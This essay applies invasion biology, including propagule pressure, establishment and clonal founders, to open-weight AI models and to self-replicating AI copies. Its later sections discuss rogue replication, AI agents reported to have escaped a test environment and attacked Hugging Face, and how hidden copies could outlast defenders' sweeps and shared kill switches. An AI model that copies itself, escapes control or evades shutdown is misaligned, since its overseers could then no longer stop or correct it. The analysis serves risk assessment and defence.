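$$n(x,t+1) = \int f(n(y,t))\,k(y,x)\,dy.$$

Here $n(y,t)$ is the number of individuals at place $y$ in year $t$, $f$ gives the number of young they produce, and $k(y,x)$ is the probability that one of these young moves from $y$ to $x$. If a thicket produces 10,000 seeds a year and 0.1% of them land in a particular valley, ten seeds arrive there each year. These seeds face the same dangers as any other small group of founders, so founder numbers still matter at the edge of the range. But the established population now supplies most of the founders, and the number that people first released matters much less.

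A single founder is sometimes enough to start a new population. One drifting fragment of the seaweed *Sargassum muticum* can do this, and the species seems to have spread 1,100 km along the coast of California in one step.

### Plant sales in the United States and New Zealand

Fertakos and Bradley compared the two stages using records of ornamental plants. According to *Under pressure*, a summary of their research, the data covered 11,408 species that American nurseries sold between 1719 and 1978. They measured propagule pressure as the number of places where nurseries sold a species, and residence time as how long it had been on the market. They classed a species as invasive if it was spreading and doing harm.

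Introduction history strongly predicted which species established, and the number of locations was a better predictor than residence time. Species sold in only eight locations were already likely to establish. But introduction history poorly predicted which species became invasive, and the relationship was only marginally significant.

The figure of eight locations counts places rather than founders, and one nursery could sell thousands of plants. A count of places should capture the advantage of having many centres of spread, so its weak relationship with invasion is more informative than a weak result for the number of plants sold would have been.

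New Zealand's records show a similar contrast. *Historical frequency of plants in nursery catalogues predicts likelihood of naturalization* (Dawes, Bufford and Hulme, 2025) draws on 29 catalogues from 1861 to 1992 and covers 956 species. Of these, 338 had naturalized, and the government listed 178 of those as environmental weeds because of their perceived effects on conservation land. The share of weeds is this high partly because the researchers chose genera that contained known weeds.

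One model was trained to distinguish naturalized species from the rest, and another to distinguish weeds from other naturalized species. Both used 12 plant traits, the number of catalogues that listed a species, and how often members of its family naturalize worldwide. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the first model scored 0.80 and the second 0.63.

Even so, naturalized species that became weeds tended to appear in more catalogues than those that did not. The median was 2 catalogues for species that had not naturalized, 4.5 for naturalized species that were not weeds and 8 for weeds. The difference between the last two groups is statistically significant, but they overlap too much for the number of catalogues to be a reliable way to identify weeds. The second model was also fitted to only about a third as many species, which probably lowered its score.

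Pfadenhauer, DiRenzo and Bradley (2024) found a similar result when they compared places. In *Human activity drives establishment, but not invasion, of non-native plants on islands*, they studied 4,308 plant species on 46 islands and archipelagos. Human land use was strongly associated with the number of established species but not with the number of invasive ones, while the reverse was true of maximum monthly temperature. They interpret land use as a proxy for propagule pressure, but like total imports, it could also reflect colonization pressure, the number of species introduced.

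### The choice of comparison group

In Britain, cultivation seems to predict invasion well. Kinlock, Dehnen-Schmutz and colleagues (2022), in *Introduction history mediates naturalization and invasiveness of cultivated plants*, examined 17,396 kinds of alien plant introduced before 1850. By the time of the study, 838 had naturalized and 31 had become invasive, which they defined as spreading and becoming abundant in natural or semi-natural habitats. After accounting for time since introduction, they found that availability in nurseries explained invasiveness better than the plants' characteristics did.

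The best predictor was whether nurseries sold the plant in 2021, long after many of these invasions could have begun. Only one of the 31 was banned from sale. Nurseries may sell a plant today because it grows easily in Britain, which would also help it invade. But availability in catalogues printed before 1888 also predicted invasiveness, which present-day popularity cannot explain.

Another difference is that Kinlock and colleagues compared invasive plants with all other introduced plants, including those that never naturalized. In such a comparison, anything that helps a plant establish will also seem to help it invade.

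Suppose nurseries sell 400 species rarely and 400 widely, and half of each group is suited to the climate. Among the rarely sold species, 50% of the suited ones and 5% of the others establish. Among the widely sold species, 90% of the suited ones and 40% of the others establish. Sales have no effect on whether an established species becomes invasive, and 30% of the suited established species and 10% of the other established species do.

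| | Rarely sold | Widely sold |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced species | 400 | 400 |
| Established | 110 | 260 |
| Invasive | 31 | 62 |
| Invasive, as a share of introduced species | 8% | 16% |
| Invasive, as a share of established species | 28% | 24% |

Among all introduced species, wide sales seem to double the risk of invasion. Among established species only, they seem to lower it slightly, because a rarely sold plant that establishes usually suits the climate very well. Neither comparison isolates the effect of sales after establishment, which is zero in this example.

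Dawes and colleagues were right to make the second comparison, but it can miss a small benefit of larger numbers unless the researcher also knows how well each species suits the place. The weak American and New Zealand results are therefore good evidence that sales poorly predict which species will become invaders, but weaker evidence that continued planting does not help an established species spread.

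### New genes and later arrivals

Ricciardi, Jones and colleagues (2011), in *Expanding the Propagule Pressure Concept to Understand the Impact of Biological Invasions*, argue that continued introductions can increase the harm a species does. They say impact depends on how abundant the invader is, how much area it occupies and how it differs ecologically from the species already there. More releases could raise the first two by helping a population recover after a crash, or by making it more likely that some individuals arrive in a good year.

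Their best examples involve genetic diversity. European green crabs had long lived on the Atlantic coast of North America when ships' ballast water brought more of them. The newcomers added genetic diversity, and the crabs then suddenly spread north into water that biologists had thought too cold for them. Canary grass, a wetland plant, invaded a wider area of North America after further introductions from several parts of Europe.

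*The spread of non‐native species* also states that mixing between populations from different sources often makes an invader more successful. An introduced population can become more genetically diverse than populations in the native range. At the edge of an expanding range, however, a few individuals start each new colony, so diversity tends to fall unless newcomers restore it.

Introduced species with low genetic diversity can still cause damage. Argentine ants introduced to California have so little genetic variety that they are less aggressive towards one another, and they form dense colonies that have expanded rapidly and replaced native species. More introductions from different sources might have made these ants less harmful.

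Domestic dogs and cats are a clearer case where the number released matters directly. They interbreed with wild relatives, and repeated releases can erode a native population's genetic distinctness even where native animals outnumber them, and even if the released animals never form a self-sustaining population. Ricciardi and colleagues consider such cases rare.

Tests for a general relationship between propagule pressure and impact gave ambiguous results. Among deer and other hoofed mammals established in New Zealand, the number released did not significantly predict ecological impact, although people had made the greatest effort to introduce red deer, the most damaging species. In the Great Lakes, six of nine stocked fish species contributed to declines in native species, compared with four of 16 unstocked species. That difference is just short of statistical significance ($p = 0.053$),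 and because most of the stocked fish belong to the salmon family, their biology could explain it instead of stocking.

The number of harmful invaders that ships brought to the Great Lakes also did not correspond to the amount of shipping. Most came from the Black, Azov and Caspian Sea region, and biologists discovered them up to two decades after shipping peaked. Ricciardi and colleagues doubt that such conspicuous, fast-breeding animals went unnoticed for so long. They conclude that where the animals came from mattered at least as much as how many arrived.

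### Separating numbers from time

A species introduced long ago has usually had more releases as well as more time to spread. In the New Zealand catalogues, the number of catalogues that listed a plant correlated at 0.93 with the years between its first and last listing. The difference in medians between weeds and other naturalized plants could therefore reflect time on sale as much as the number of plants sold.

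*Asymmetric flows and drivers of herbaceous plant invasion success among Mediterranean-climate regions* found that residence time was the most important predictor of invasion success in California, central Chile and south-western Australia. It notes that residence time combines several causes, including growing propagule pressure and time to adapt.

Data on Hawaii's garden plants suggest that time since introduction, like the numbers introduced, may matter most before establishment. Schmidt and Drake (2011), in *Time since Introduction, Seed Mass, and Genome Size Predict Successful Invaders*, counted 7,866 ornamental species cultivated there between 1840 and 1999. Of the 815 introduced more than 80 years before the study, 253 had naturalized and 90 were classified as weeds. Among the other 7,051 species, 167 had naturalized and 51 were classified as weeds. The older introductions were much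 more likely to have naturalized (31% against 2.4%). But if all the weeds were also naturalized, the share of naturalized species that had become weeds was similar, at 36% for the older introductions and 31% for the newer ones.

The green crab is better evidence of an effect separate from time, because the population was already old when its range suddenly expanded. Time alone would not explain why the expansion followed the arrival of new genetic types, although a change in the environment might. But the example does not separate the effect of the number of crabs from the effect of their origin, since a few crabs from a colder coast might have been enough even if a thousand more from the original source might have changed nothing. Canary grass has the same problem, because its later introductions brought both more plants and new genes.

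### Measuring impact

Establishment is a yes-or-no outcome in most data sets, whereas impact can take many forms. Haubrock, Everts and colleagues, in *The impacts of biological invasions*, define impact as any measurable change that an introduced species causes in nature, the economy or society, whether good or bad. Two introduced species of rabbitfish have turned algal forests on Mediterranean reefs into bare rock, yet in Cyprus they rank first in both the volume and the value of the catch. Their impact would therefore be negative in a study of reefs but positive in a study of fishing income.

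Impact also depends on location and can take decades to appear. Wild parsnip had grown in North America for two centuries when one of its insect enemies arrived from Europe, and the plant rapidly evolved to become more toxic. A researcher who measured its effects before the insect arrived would have recorded a less toxic plant.

Official lists of harmful species are convenient data, but which species they include depends partly on which ones get attention. Botanists may notice a common garden plant in a nature reserve sooner than an obscure one, which would create a link between sales and recorded harm even if sales had no effect on actual harm.

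A fair test would include only established populations and record the number of individuals released, the dates and the sources separately. Researchers would then measure the same kinds of impact at each site, using the same methods and after the same number of years, without knowing the number released. They would need to continue long enough to see whether any early difference lasts. Ricciardi and colleagues suggest experiments in enclosed model ecosystems that vary the number, frequency and variety of introductions and track the effects on the resident species. Such experiments could separate causes that are mixed together in historical records, but not over the decades that some impacts take to develop.

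### More established species, more harmful ones

Even if propagule pressure has no effect after establishment, it can increase the number of harmful species by letting more species establish. In the invented example, selling the 400 popular species as rarely as the others would cut the number of invasive species among them from 62 to 31. *Under pressure* makes the same point about American nurseries, which now sell introduced plants at thousands of locations. If a third of newly naturalized plants become weeds, as in Hawaii, preventing 30 from naturalizing would avoid about ten weeds, even if nobody could predict which ten.

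Data from lakes, rivers and seas support this reasoning. Ricciardi and colleagues report that the number of invaders that severely reduce native populations rises in proportion to the total number of introduced species, after allowing for the size of the area. We would expect this if each new species had a roughly constant chance of being harmful.

However, the chance varies with the source of the species. Animals unlike anything in the receiving lake or forest tend to do more damage, because native species have no experience of them. Ricciardi and colleagues therefore warn that introducing fewer individuals may not proportionally reduce the risk of highly disruptive invaders unless those individuals also come from fewer regions or by fewer transport routes. They also recommend preventing further introductions of established species, especially from new regions, because even a few newcomers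 could bring the genes that a previously harmless population needs to spread.

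## Open-weight AI models as introductions

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, copy and run. Its developer has little control over where the copies end up, much like a nursery that sells shrubs. Several writers have compared AI with invading organisms. The World Economic Forum's *AI weeds* (2018) used the term for simple algorithms that go rogue and could choke the internet. Perrigo's *How Rogue AI Could Act Like an Invasive Species* (2026), written after OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts open-weight models, suggested that invasive species could help people understand the risks of an escape.

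Biologists have also joined the debate, but they usually make other comparisons. TechRadar's *Experts warn 'evolving AI is like an invasive species'* quotes researchers who discuss evolution in general, using the examples of bacteria that resist antibiotics and pests that resist pesticides. They worry mainly about what AI might evolve into, rather than whether a population survives at all, which is the question propagule pressure addresses.

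### The dispute over evolvable AI

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels warned about "evolvable AI" in the journal PNAS. The term refers to AI systems that copy themselves and pass on their differences, so that the versions best at copying become more common. Their abstract, reprinted in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people control the copying and decide which versions to keep, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which copies multiply in an open environment and people lose that control. They argue that ecosystem scenarios reliably produce cheating, parasitism and deception, even in very simple systems.

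An AI system could harm people without being more intelligent than they are. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates far more intelligent hosts. It adds that AI and people depend on some of the same resources, so an AI that replicates efficiently would eventually divert some that people need.

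The philosopher Maarten Boudry considers this danger real but distant. Boudry and Friederich (2025) had argued in *The Selfish Machine* that AI systems are domesticated, because people select them for traits such as obedience, and that the grave danger would come if they went feral. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, a longer version of a commentary in PNAS, Boudry applies this argument to the Darwin Gödel Machine, an experimental program that rewrites its own code. Müller and colleagues had cited the program as a step towards an ecosystem scenario. Boudry replies that the process is still a form of breeding, because people chose the coding tests that determine which versions produce offspring.

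Open-weight models are a harder case for Boudry, because no single breeder controls them. The PNAS article argues that when many users, hobbyists and competitors copy and modify models, the result "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology". Boudry answers that crops and dogs also had thousands of independent breeders, who bred them for different traits. If some people breed AI for crime, the harm comes from their intentions, not from blind evolution.

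That is a good answer to the claim that open models are already evolving in the wild, but it is little help in judging whether one could survive there. Gardeners also had varied preferences, and some of their plants could naturalize without any gardener wanting a weed. However, a garden shrub can seed itself because its wild ancestors did, and AI models have no wild ancestors. One reader of Boudry's essay made the related point that even feral dogs keep many of the traits people bred into them. But developers train models to write software and operate computers, and a self-sustaining copy would need both abilities.

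Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, say that people should not wait for certainty when the possible harm includes the collapse of society. They argue that breeders can judge complex systems only by their behaviour, so testing may miss rare but catastrophic failures. They take the fact that models have already copied themselves in tests as evidence that the threat may be near. Landymore, in *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, reports a security expert's caution that such tests use targets that are easier to breach than real networks.

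In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry objects that the precautionary principle ignores the benefits people forgo, as when opposition to nuclear power led to more deaths from fossil fuels. Boudry also points out that breeders judged dogs by their behaviour for thousands of years without understanding their genes. That comparison is less reassuring for open-weight models because, unlike dogs, they can be copied thousands of times before anyone notices a fault.

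The two sides agree more than their titles suggest. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents and thinks it plausible that some AI will eventually go feral, by accident or through malice. But Boudry expects something like the long contest between computer viruses and antivirus software, in which neither wins permanently.

### From download to self-sustaining population

The stages of a biological invasion help to separate events that people tend to run together when they talk about an AI "escape".

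| Stage | Garden plant | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Transport | A nursery imports the plant and a gardener buys it | Someone downloads the weights |
| Introduction | Seeds land outside the garden | A copy runs and acts outside anyone's control |
| Establishment | Wild plants replace those that die | Copies obtain computing power and replace losses without human help |
| Spread | Offspring colonise new places | Copies sustain themselves on new networks or kinds of machine |

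The owner of a downloaded model provides the computer and pays for the electricity, and the model stops running when the owner switches it off. Most downloads therefore don't show whether the model could survive unaided, just as growing thousands of houseplants indoors doesn't show whether the species can survive frost.

A reader who commented on Boudry's second essay argued that the agents in the Hugging Face attack had broken out of an isolated test environment, and that this erased the boundary between domesticated and feral AI. In the terms used for species, leaving captivity is only an introduction. A budgerigar that escapes in Britain, for example, soon dies. To count as established, the agents would have had to keep themselves running and replace lost copies indefinitely. They were also OpenAI's own agents, so the attack shows that a system can get out of control without anyone releasing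 its weights.

METR, a group that evaluates AI models, published an analysis in 2024 of what it called rogue replication. To establish themselves, copies of an AI model would have to obtain money or computing power and avoid being shut down, and METR found no decisive barrier to their doing so on a large scale. The British government's AI Security Institute tests for similar abilities, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* sorts the tests into obtaining weights, obtaining resources, replicating onto computers and persisting there.

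Open release removes the first of these obstacles. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a copy of a closed model has a 5% chance of obtaining its own weights and a 50% chance of completing each of the other three steps. If the steps are independent, it completes all four 0.6% of the time. If the weights are already public, the chance is 12.5%, twenty times higher. But if one of the other steps is practically impossible, public weights make no difference.

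*Personality self-replicators* describes agents, such as those built with the open-source program OpenClaw, that consist of a few text files and use a language model for their thinking. Such an agent can reproduce by copying only these files, which is much easier than moving the weights of a large model. But the new copy still needs access to a model, so it depends more on outside resources. The propagule here is the set of files, so the number of times people have downloaded a model's weights is a poor indicator of how many such agents exist.

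### What downloads, models and servers measure

For AI, the nearest equivalent of propagule pressure is the number of running copies of one model that have escaped their owners' control. Nobody records that number, so researchers would have to use a proxy, as they do for insects in cargo.

Downloads of a named model, like sales of a named plant, are counted for one "species" at a time, so they are a possible proxy for its propagule pressure. But they are a poor measure of the number of founders. Some people download a model and never run it, while a company may download it once and run it on a thousand machines. Automated systems may also download the same files repeatedly.

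A model with fewer downloads can have higher propagule pressure than one with more. Suppose people download model A a million times and model B 100,000 times, and 5% of downloads of each lead to a lasting installation with three running copies. If one in 10,000 of A's copies gets out of control, A has 15 founders. If B's users mostly let it act without supervision, and one in 200 of its copies gets out of control, B has 75.

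The number of different models is closer to colonization pressure, the number of species introduced. Hugging Face hosts more than two million models, but many are modified versions of others, and it is unclear how many "species" they represent. If a modification changes only a model's tone, the two versions probably have the same chance of surviving unaided, and counting them separately exaggerates colonization pressure. Counting them separately makes more sense if the modification removes safety training or adds the ability to control a computer.

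Species can't normally take abilities from one another, but AI models might. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* compares this possibility to bacteria acquiring resistance genes from unrelated bacteria. It also reports the PNAS paper's idea that a language model could work out which functions it lacks and find code to supply them. A large variety of public models and software could then help every model, instead of only adding more candidates. In that case, colonization pressure would directly affect each model's chance of establishing, whereas for plants and animals the effect is usually indirect.

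Internet scans can count servers that run a model and answer requests from strangers. Running a model is a later stage than downloading it, so scans leave out files that nobody uses. They also miss every copy behind a firewall, and they cannot easily distinguish a server that someone forgot to secure from one that no person controls. A high count could show that many owners are careless without showing that any model has escaped cultivation.

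A scan also counts the copies running on one day, whereas propagule pressure counts arrivals. If scans always find about 10,000 servers and each stays online for two months on average, about 60,000 new ones appear each year. If each stays online for two years on average, about 5,000 do. Researchers need repeated scans to tell these cases apart, and even then a server that changes its address can look like one departure and one arrival.

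### When more releases make no lasting difference

Uncontrolled copies of a model, like animals, persist as a population only if new ones replace those that are lost. Suppose each copy produces new copies at rate $b$ and disappears at a higher rate $d$, because someone switches off the machine, repairs it or deletes the files. Every line of copies then eventually dies out, no matter how many lines people start.

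A steady supply of new founders can hide this. If $A$ new copies get out of control each month, the population stops growing when gains equal losses, $A + bN = dN$, so its average size is

$$N = \frac{A}{d-b}.$$

With 1,000 new founders a month, $b = 0.3$ and $d = 0.5$, about 5,000 copies would be running at any time. Doubling the supply would double the population. A monthly count would look stable and might convince people that the copies had established, but if the supply stopped, the population would halve about every three and a half months.

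Releases have a more lasting effect if copies can change. In this example, each founder leads to an average of 1.5 further copies before its line ends, so a million founders would produce 1.5 million. If one in ten million of these were a variant that could replicate faster than it was lost, the chance of at least one appearing would be about 14%. With ten million founders, the chance would be 78%. If each copy instead made an average of 0.91 copies before disappearing, up from 0.6, a million founders would produce about ten million further copies, with a 63% chance of at least one such variant. This increase of about half in the replication rate would therefore have nearly as large an effect as the tenfold increase in founders.

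Extra releases of a model that cannot replace its losses can have a lasting effect only if copies vary and pass on their differences, because each release is then another chance for the model to improve. According to the HUN-REN summary, AI could improve by design and pass on what it had learned, so useful changes might be far more common than random mutations. Nobody has measured how common they would be, and the effect of extra releases depends heavily on that number.

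In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic warned that some models might soon be able to replace their losses. *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the company's experiments suggested small models may be months away from being able to replicate on devices such as smart ovens and cheap television boxes. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) notes that the warning concerns cheap, freely available models. Anthropic expected such systems to spread slowly but to be difficult to shut down, since no single switch would stop them all. It advised people to make devices more secure and to prepare for a world in which replicators are "here to stay".

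Slow growth is enough for establishment, but it leaves time to respond. If a population grows by 10% a month, 100 copies take about eight years to become a million. Starting with 1,000 copies would shorten this by two years. Once new copies reliably outnumber lost ones, the number released mainly affects how much time defenders have. Anthropic's forecast is about what small models may soon be able to do, so it is weaker evidence than an observed population would be. Devices also differ, so a model that spreads well among one brand of television box may stop spreading once it has reached them all.

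### Thresholds and imperfect control

In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) accept the distinction between breeders and ecosystems but argue that regulators need a repeatable way to tell when a system is moving from one to the other. They want regulators to ask "Can this system become a lineage?" and propose assessing whether it can create new instances, whether changes persist in the copies, what produces variation, what selects among the variants, and what outside resources the system can access, such as web browsers and cloud computers.

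Release decisions would then depend on specific limits. A system could not acquire cloud computing or deploy itself without supervision. Developers would have to be able to revoke each variant, and they would also record how versions descend from one another, run shutdown tests and arrange independent logs of risky actions.

These limits are more useful than a general warning because an auditor can check them. But most are yes-or-no requirements, and none measures how quickly new copies replace lost ones, which determines whether a lineage lasts. The limits are also much easier to apply to a model that runs on its developer's computers. Someone who has downloaded the weights can run the model without the logs and may be able to remove the mechanism for revoking it. For open-weight models, the best time to apply these limits is before release.

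According to the HUN-REN summary, the PNAS paper goes beyond thresholds and recommends central human control of AI reproduction that is "absolute and complete", because imperfect control favours the copies that escape it. Suppose 1,000 of a million uncontrolled copies are good at hiding, and each sweep by defenders removes 99% of the ordinary copies but only half of the hidden ones. After two sweeps, about 100 ordinary copies and 250 hidden ones remain. The hidden copies have grown from 0.1% to about 70% of the population, so a third sweep would remove less than two-thirds of what is left.

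Imperfect control can still be worthwhile. In the same example, it cut the population from a million copies to 350. Spongy moths in a sparse colony may fail to find mates, but a program that copies itself doesn't need one, so defenders can't count on an Allee effect to eliminate the remaining copies. Whether those 350 recover depends on whether they can still replace their losses while defenders improve their methods. Boudry concedes that feral AI would be very hard to eliminate completely, but thinks defenders could limit it with the help of AI systems that remain under control.

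### Arguments for and against open release

The main objection to open release is that nobody can undo it. Anthropic wrote in a statement on open-weight models that "once weights are released they cannot be withdrawn", and that it is very difficult to apply safeguards to them or monitor their use. A nursery that stops selling a plant has the same problem, because the plants already sold stay in people's gardens. Open release also increases the number of trials, since many more people can run the model, modify it or let a copy get out of control.

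Anthropic opposes banning American businesses from using open-weight models, arguing that criminals are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. The company sells access to closed models and acknowledges that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, so its position goes against its commercial interest. The argument is stronger for deliberate misuse than for accidents. Lawful gardeners and shipowners introduced many invasive species without meaning any harm, and a careless business could similarly lose control of an AI agent.

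Open release also has benefits for safety. Outside researchers can examine the weights, repeat a developer's tests and look for faults that the developer missed. Organisations can run a model on their own computers to find and repair security weaknesses, even if they cannot pay for a closed model or do not want to send it their data. These repairs reduce the number of insecure devices on which uncontrolled copies can run.

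The defensive benefit of open release makes up for the extra trials only if it reduces replication enough. Suppose that without open release, ten copies get out of control and each produces an average of 1.1 others before it disappears. If their lines of descent are independent, there is a 61% chance that at least one lasts. If open release increases the number of founders to 100 but helps defenders cut replication to 0.9, every line eventually dies out. If it cuts replication only to 1.05, the chance that at least one lasts rises to 99%. Open release can therefore increase the risk even when it helps defenders, if replication stays above 1.

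The effect of a release also depends on which models are already public. If several similar models are available, another one adds few new opportunities for an accident, and its benefits may easily outweigh the added risk. The first public model that can replace its own losses would create a new risk, even if few people downloaded it. Its developer would have good reason to test for that ability before release and hold back the weights if the results were unclear, since a closed model can still be released later.

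## Whether identical AI copies count as separate founders

Identical copies of an AI model may not count as separate founders, because whatever stops one may stop them all. The simplest formulas for predicting establishment treat every founder as an independent trial, so under them a thousand escaped copies would have a thousand chances to start a lasting population. Some plants and animals also arrive as genetically identical founders.

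### Clones that established

Marbled crayfish are all female, and their eggs develop without fertilisation, so each daughter is a copy of its mother apart from new mutations. Maiakovska, Andriantsoa and colleagues (2021), in *Genome analysis of the monoclonal marbled crayfish reveals genetic separation*, trace all known marbled crayfish to a population that began in 1995. Biologists first detected the species in Madagascar around 2006, and within about 15 years it occupied 100,000 square kilometres there. In Lake Reilingen, a nine-hectare lake in Germany, Maiakovska and colleagues estimated a population of 192,000 crayfish, with a standard error of 67,000.

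These crayfish probably all descend from one individual, but people may have started each wild population by releasing several into the same lake, and nobody recorded how many. The species therefore shows that identical founders can establish in many habitats, but not how often a single founder succeeds. Some European reports describe one crayfish or a small group that appeared only briefly, probably after a recent release.

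Japanese knotweed has almost no genetic diversity in Europe and North America, and botanists think the introduced plants come from one female. For *General‐purpose genotypes and evolution of higher plasticity in clonality underlie knotweed invasion*, Wang, Liao and colleagues (2025) grew knotweed from 128 populations in two Chinese gardens with different climates. The number of shoots differed more between the gardens for plants from introduced populations than for plants from China or Japan. A plant that adjusts its growth to local conditions can live in many places without genetic variety. *The Relative Importance of Genetic Diversity and Phenotypic Plasticity* reports that alligator weed has high genetic diversity in the United States and extremely little in China, yet seems to have filled its potential climatic range in both.

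Clones are common among successful invaders. *Dnmt1 mediates epigenetic restriction of invasive traits in clonal crayfish* reports that they make up 70% of the plants in the main global database of invasive species. *Unravelling the Paradox of Loss of Genetic Variation during Invasion* reports that clonal organisms are more than four times over-represented among invertebrate pests. These figures leave out the clones that failed. They also don't show that being identical is an advantage, because clonal species also benefit from not needing a mate.

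### Why varied founders do better on average

In a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experimental studies, the ecologist Anders Forsman found that more varied groups of founders established more successfully. The analysis controlled for population size, according to *Biological invasions, climate change and genomics*. In *There is strength in diversity!*, a summary of their wider review of plants, animals and bacteria, Forsman and Wennersten (2015) report that variety generally helps more in stressful conditions than in mild ones.

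This result is compatible with the success of the crayfish. Suppose half of a species' genetic types can live in a certain lake, and each founder of a suitable type has a 20% chance of starting a population. Ten founders of one randomly chosen type succeed 45% of the time, because half of the time the whole group is unsuitable. Ten founders of independently chosen types succeed 65% of the time, and ten founders of a type known to suit the lake succeed 89% of the time. Variety therefore helps when nobody knows which type will do well, but a clone that happens to suit many places can do better without it.

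Experiments also suggest that the benefit of adding founders or mixing genetic types depends on which clone arrives. *Benefits of increased colonist quantity and genetic diversity for colonization* describes introductions of one or nine water fleas, drawn from nine genetic types. Types with larger bodies gained less from extra founders, and types that multiplied quickly tended to gain less from being mixed with others.

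In *An Established Plant Invader May Still Benefit From Increasing Genetic Diversity*, Watermann, Durka and Erfmeier (2025) sowed 100 ragwort seeds in each of 270 containers, using seed mixtures that varied in genetic diversity. Greater diversity could help plants from the invasive range during early establishment, but plants from the native range tended to do worse with it. The invasive mixtures differed very little in diversity, so a larger benefit could easily have gone undetected.

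### Separate accidents and shared weaknesses

An AI copy can disappear because its disk fails, its owner reinstalls the operating system or nobody pays the hosting bill. These losses are largely independent if the copies run on different machines with different owners. Copies in different countries are also less likely to disappear in the same power cut or police raid.

Other dangers threaten every copy, wherever it runs. If all the copies get into computers through the same software flaw, one update can block them all. Antivirus companies can distribute a single detection rule worldwide. The copies may also make the same bad decision, such as trusting a server that investigators control.

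If each copy independently has a 1% chance of persisting, the chance that at least one of 1,000 copies persists is $1-0.99^{1000}$, or 99.996%. Adding a 50% chance of an event that ends every copy lowers this to about 50%, and it stays there with 10,000 copies. The risk of a flood can limit the chance that animals released at one site establish in the same way. The last column of the table shows the result of dividing the copies equally among ten variants, each with its own independent 50% risk of such an event.

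| Copies | Independent fates | One shared 50% risk | Ten variants with separate 50% risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 4.8% | 4.9% |
| 100 | 63% | 32% | 39% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 50% | 98% |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 50% | 99.9% |

Variety among ten copies makes almost no difference to the chance that at least one persists, because ordinary accidents will probably eliminate them all. Dividing 1,000 copies into ten variants nearly doubles that chance, whereas adding another 9,000 identical copies doesn't change it.

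### The WannaCry worm

The copies of WannaCry, a program that copied itself between Windows computers in May 2017, shared a weakness of this kind. The program encrypted people's files and demanded a ransom. Within days it had reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, using a flaw that Microsoft had fixed two months earlier but many owners had not patched.

Before doing any damage, each copy of the WannaCry worm tried to contact an unregistered web address, and it shut down if it got an answer. On the first day of the outbreak, the British security researcher Marcus Hutchins registered the address to track the worm. From then on, most new copies stopped as soon as they started. Running on hospital, factory and home computers around the world did not protect the copies, because they all made the same check.

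Some copies survived the event because they ran on networks that could not reach the address, so they never got the answer that would have stopped them. When copies can survive a shared event, the number of copies matters again. In the earlier example, suppose the shared event still has a 50% chance of happening but removes each copy with 99% probability instead of removing them all. The chance that at least one copy persists is then 55% with 1,000 copies, 82% with 10,000 and almost 100% with 100,000.

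Unlike WannaCry, an AI agent might notice that other copies were shutting down and change its behaviour. This would help only if some copies survived long enough to react. If they all reacted in the same way, the reaction could become another shared weakness.

### How often different models make the same mistakes

Nobody has measured how often escaped copies would fail together, but *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the errors of 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies, so better models may provide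 less variety.

How much AI models overlap depends heavily on the task and on which models are compared. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, while those of human forecasters typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. At 0.77, averaging three forecasts reduces random error only as much as averaging about 1.2 independent ones. But *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini across 62 tasks, although a group of other leading models averaged 0.90.

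*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested models that judge other models' answers. The average correlation between errors was 0.42 for leading models from different companies and 0.07 for a leading model and an open-weight one. Copies of a strong model and a weaker one might therefore fail together less often than copies of two strong models.

Jo (2026) argues in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that whether models agree "too much" depends on how much agreement we would expect from independent models, and on which models and questions we choose. For example, two models with nothing in common will both fail more often on hard questions than on easy ones. Their errors will therefore be correlated on a test that mixes hard and easy questions, even if the models share no particular misconception.

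Survival depends on how often all the copies fail at once, which correlations between pairs cannot determine. Suppose three copies each fail half the time. If their failures are fully independent, all three fail 12.5% of the time. Now suppose instead that either all three fail or exactly one does, with the four possible outcomes equally likely. Each copy still fails half the time and every pair is still uncorrelated, but all three fail 25% of the time.

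Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proved this point in general and tested 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 models failed 17 of the 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, more than twice the 2.3% predicted from the correlations between pairs of models. With only 17 such problems, the 95% interval is wide, from 3.0% to 8.1%.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows why a mixture of models could still be hard to eliminate. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84% of questions, compared with 91% for the best single model, but at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. A person consulting the models has to know which answer to trust, but a population of AI copies does not, because any copies that choose well can multiply while the rest disappear.

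These studies compare different models answering test questions, which is very different from copies of one model trying to avoid deletion. Two copies with the same weights and instructions probably share at least as many weaknesses as two unrelated models. But copies do not always give the same answer, because language models usually generate text partly at random.

This randomness may make some of the copies' successes and failures independent. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for groups of questions that one model tended to get right or wrong together in repeated runs. Ali detected none when the answers were drawn independently, but groups appeared when all the questions in a run shared a random seed (the number that determines the random choices) or the same worked examples in the prompt. Getting one question right by chance therefore doesn't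 seem to make a run more likely to get another right, unless the questions share a seed or examples. But every run can still have a high chance of getting the same question wrong.

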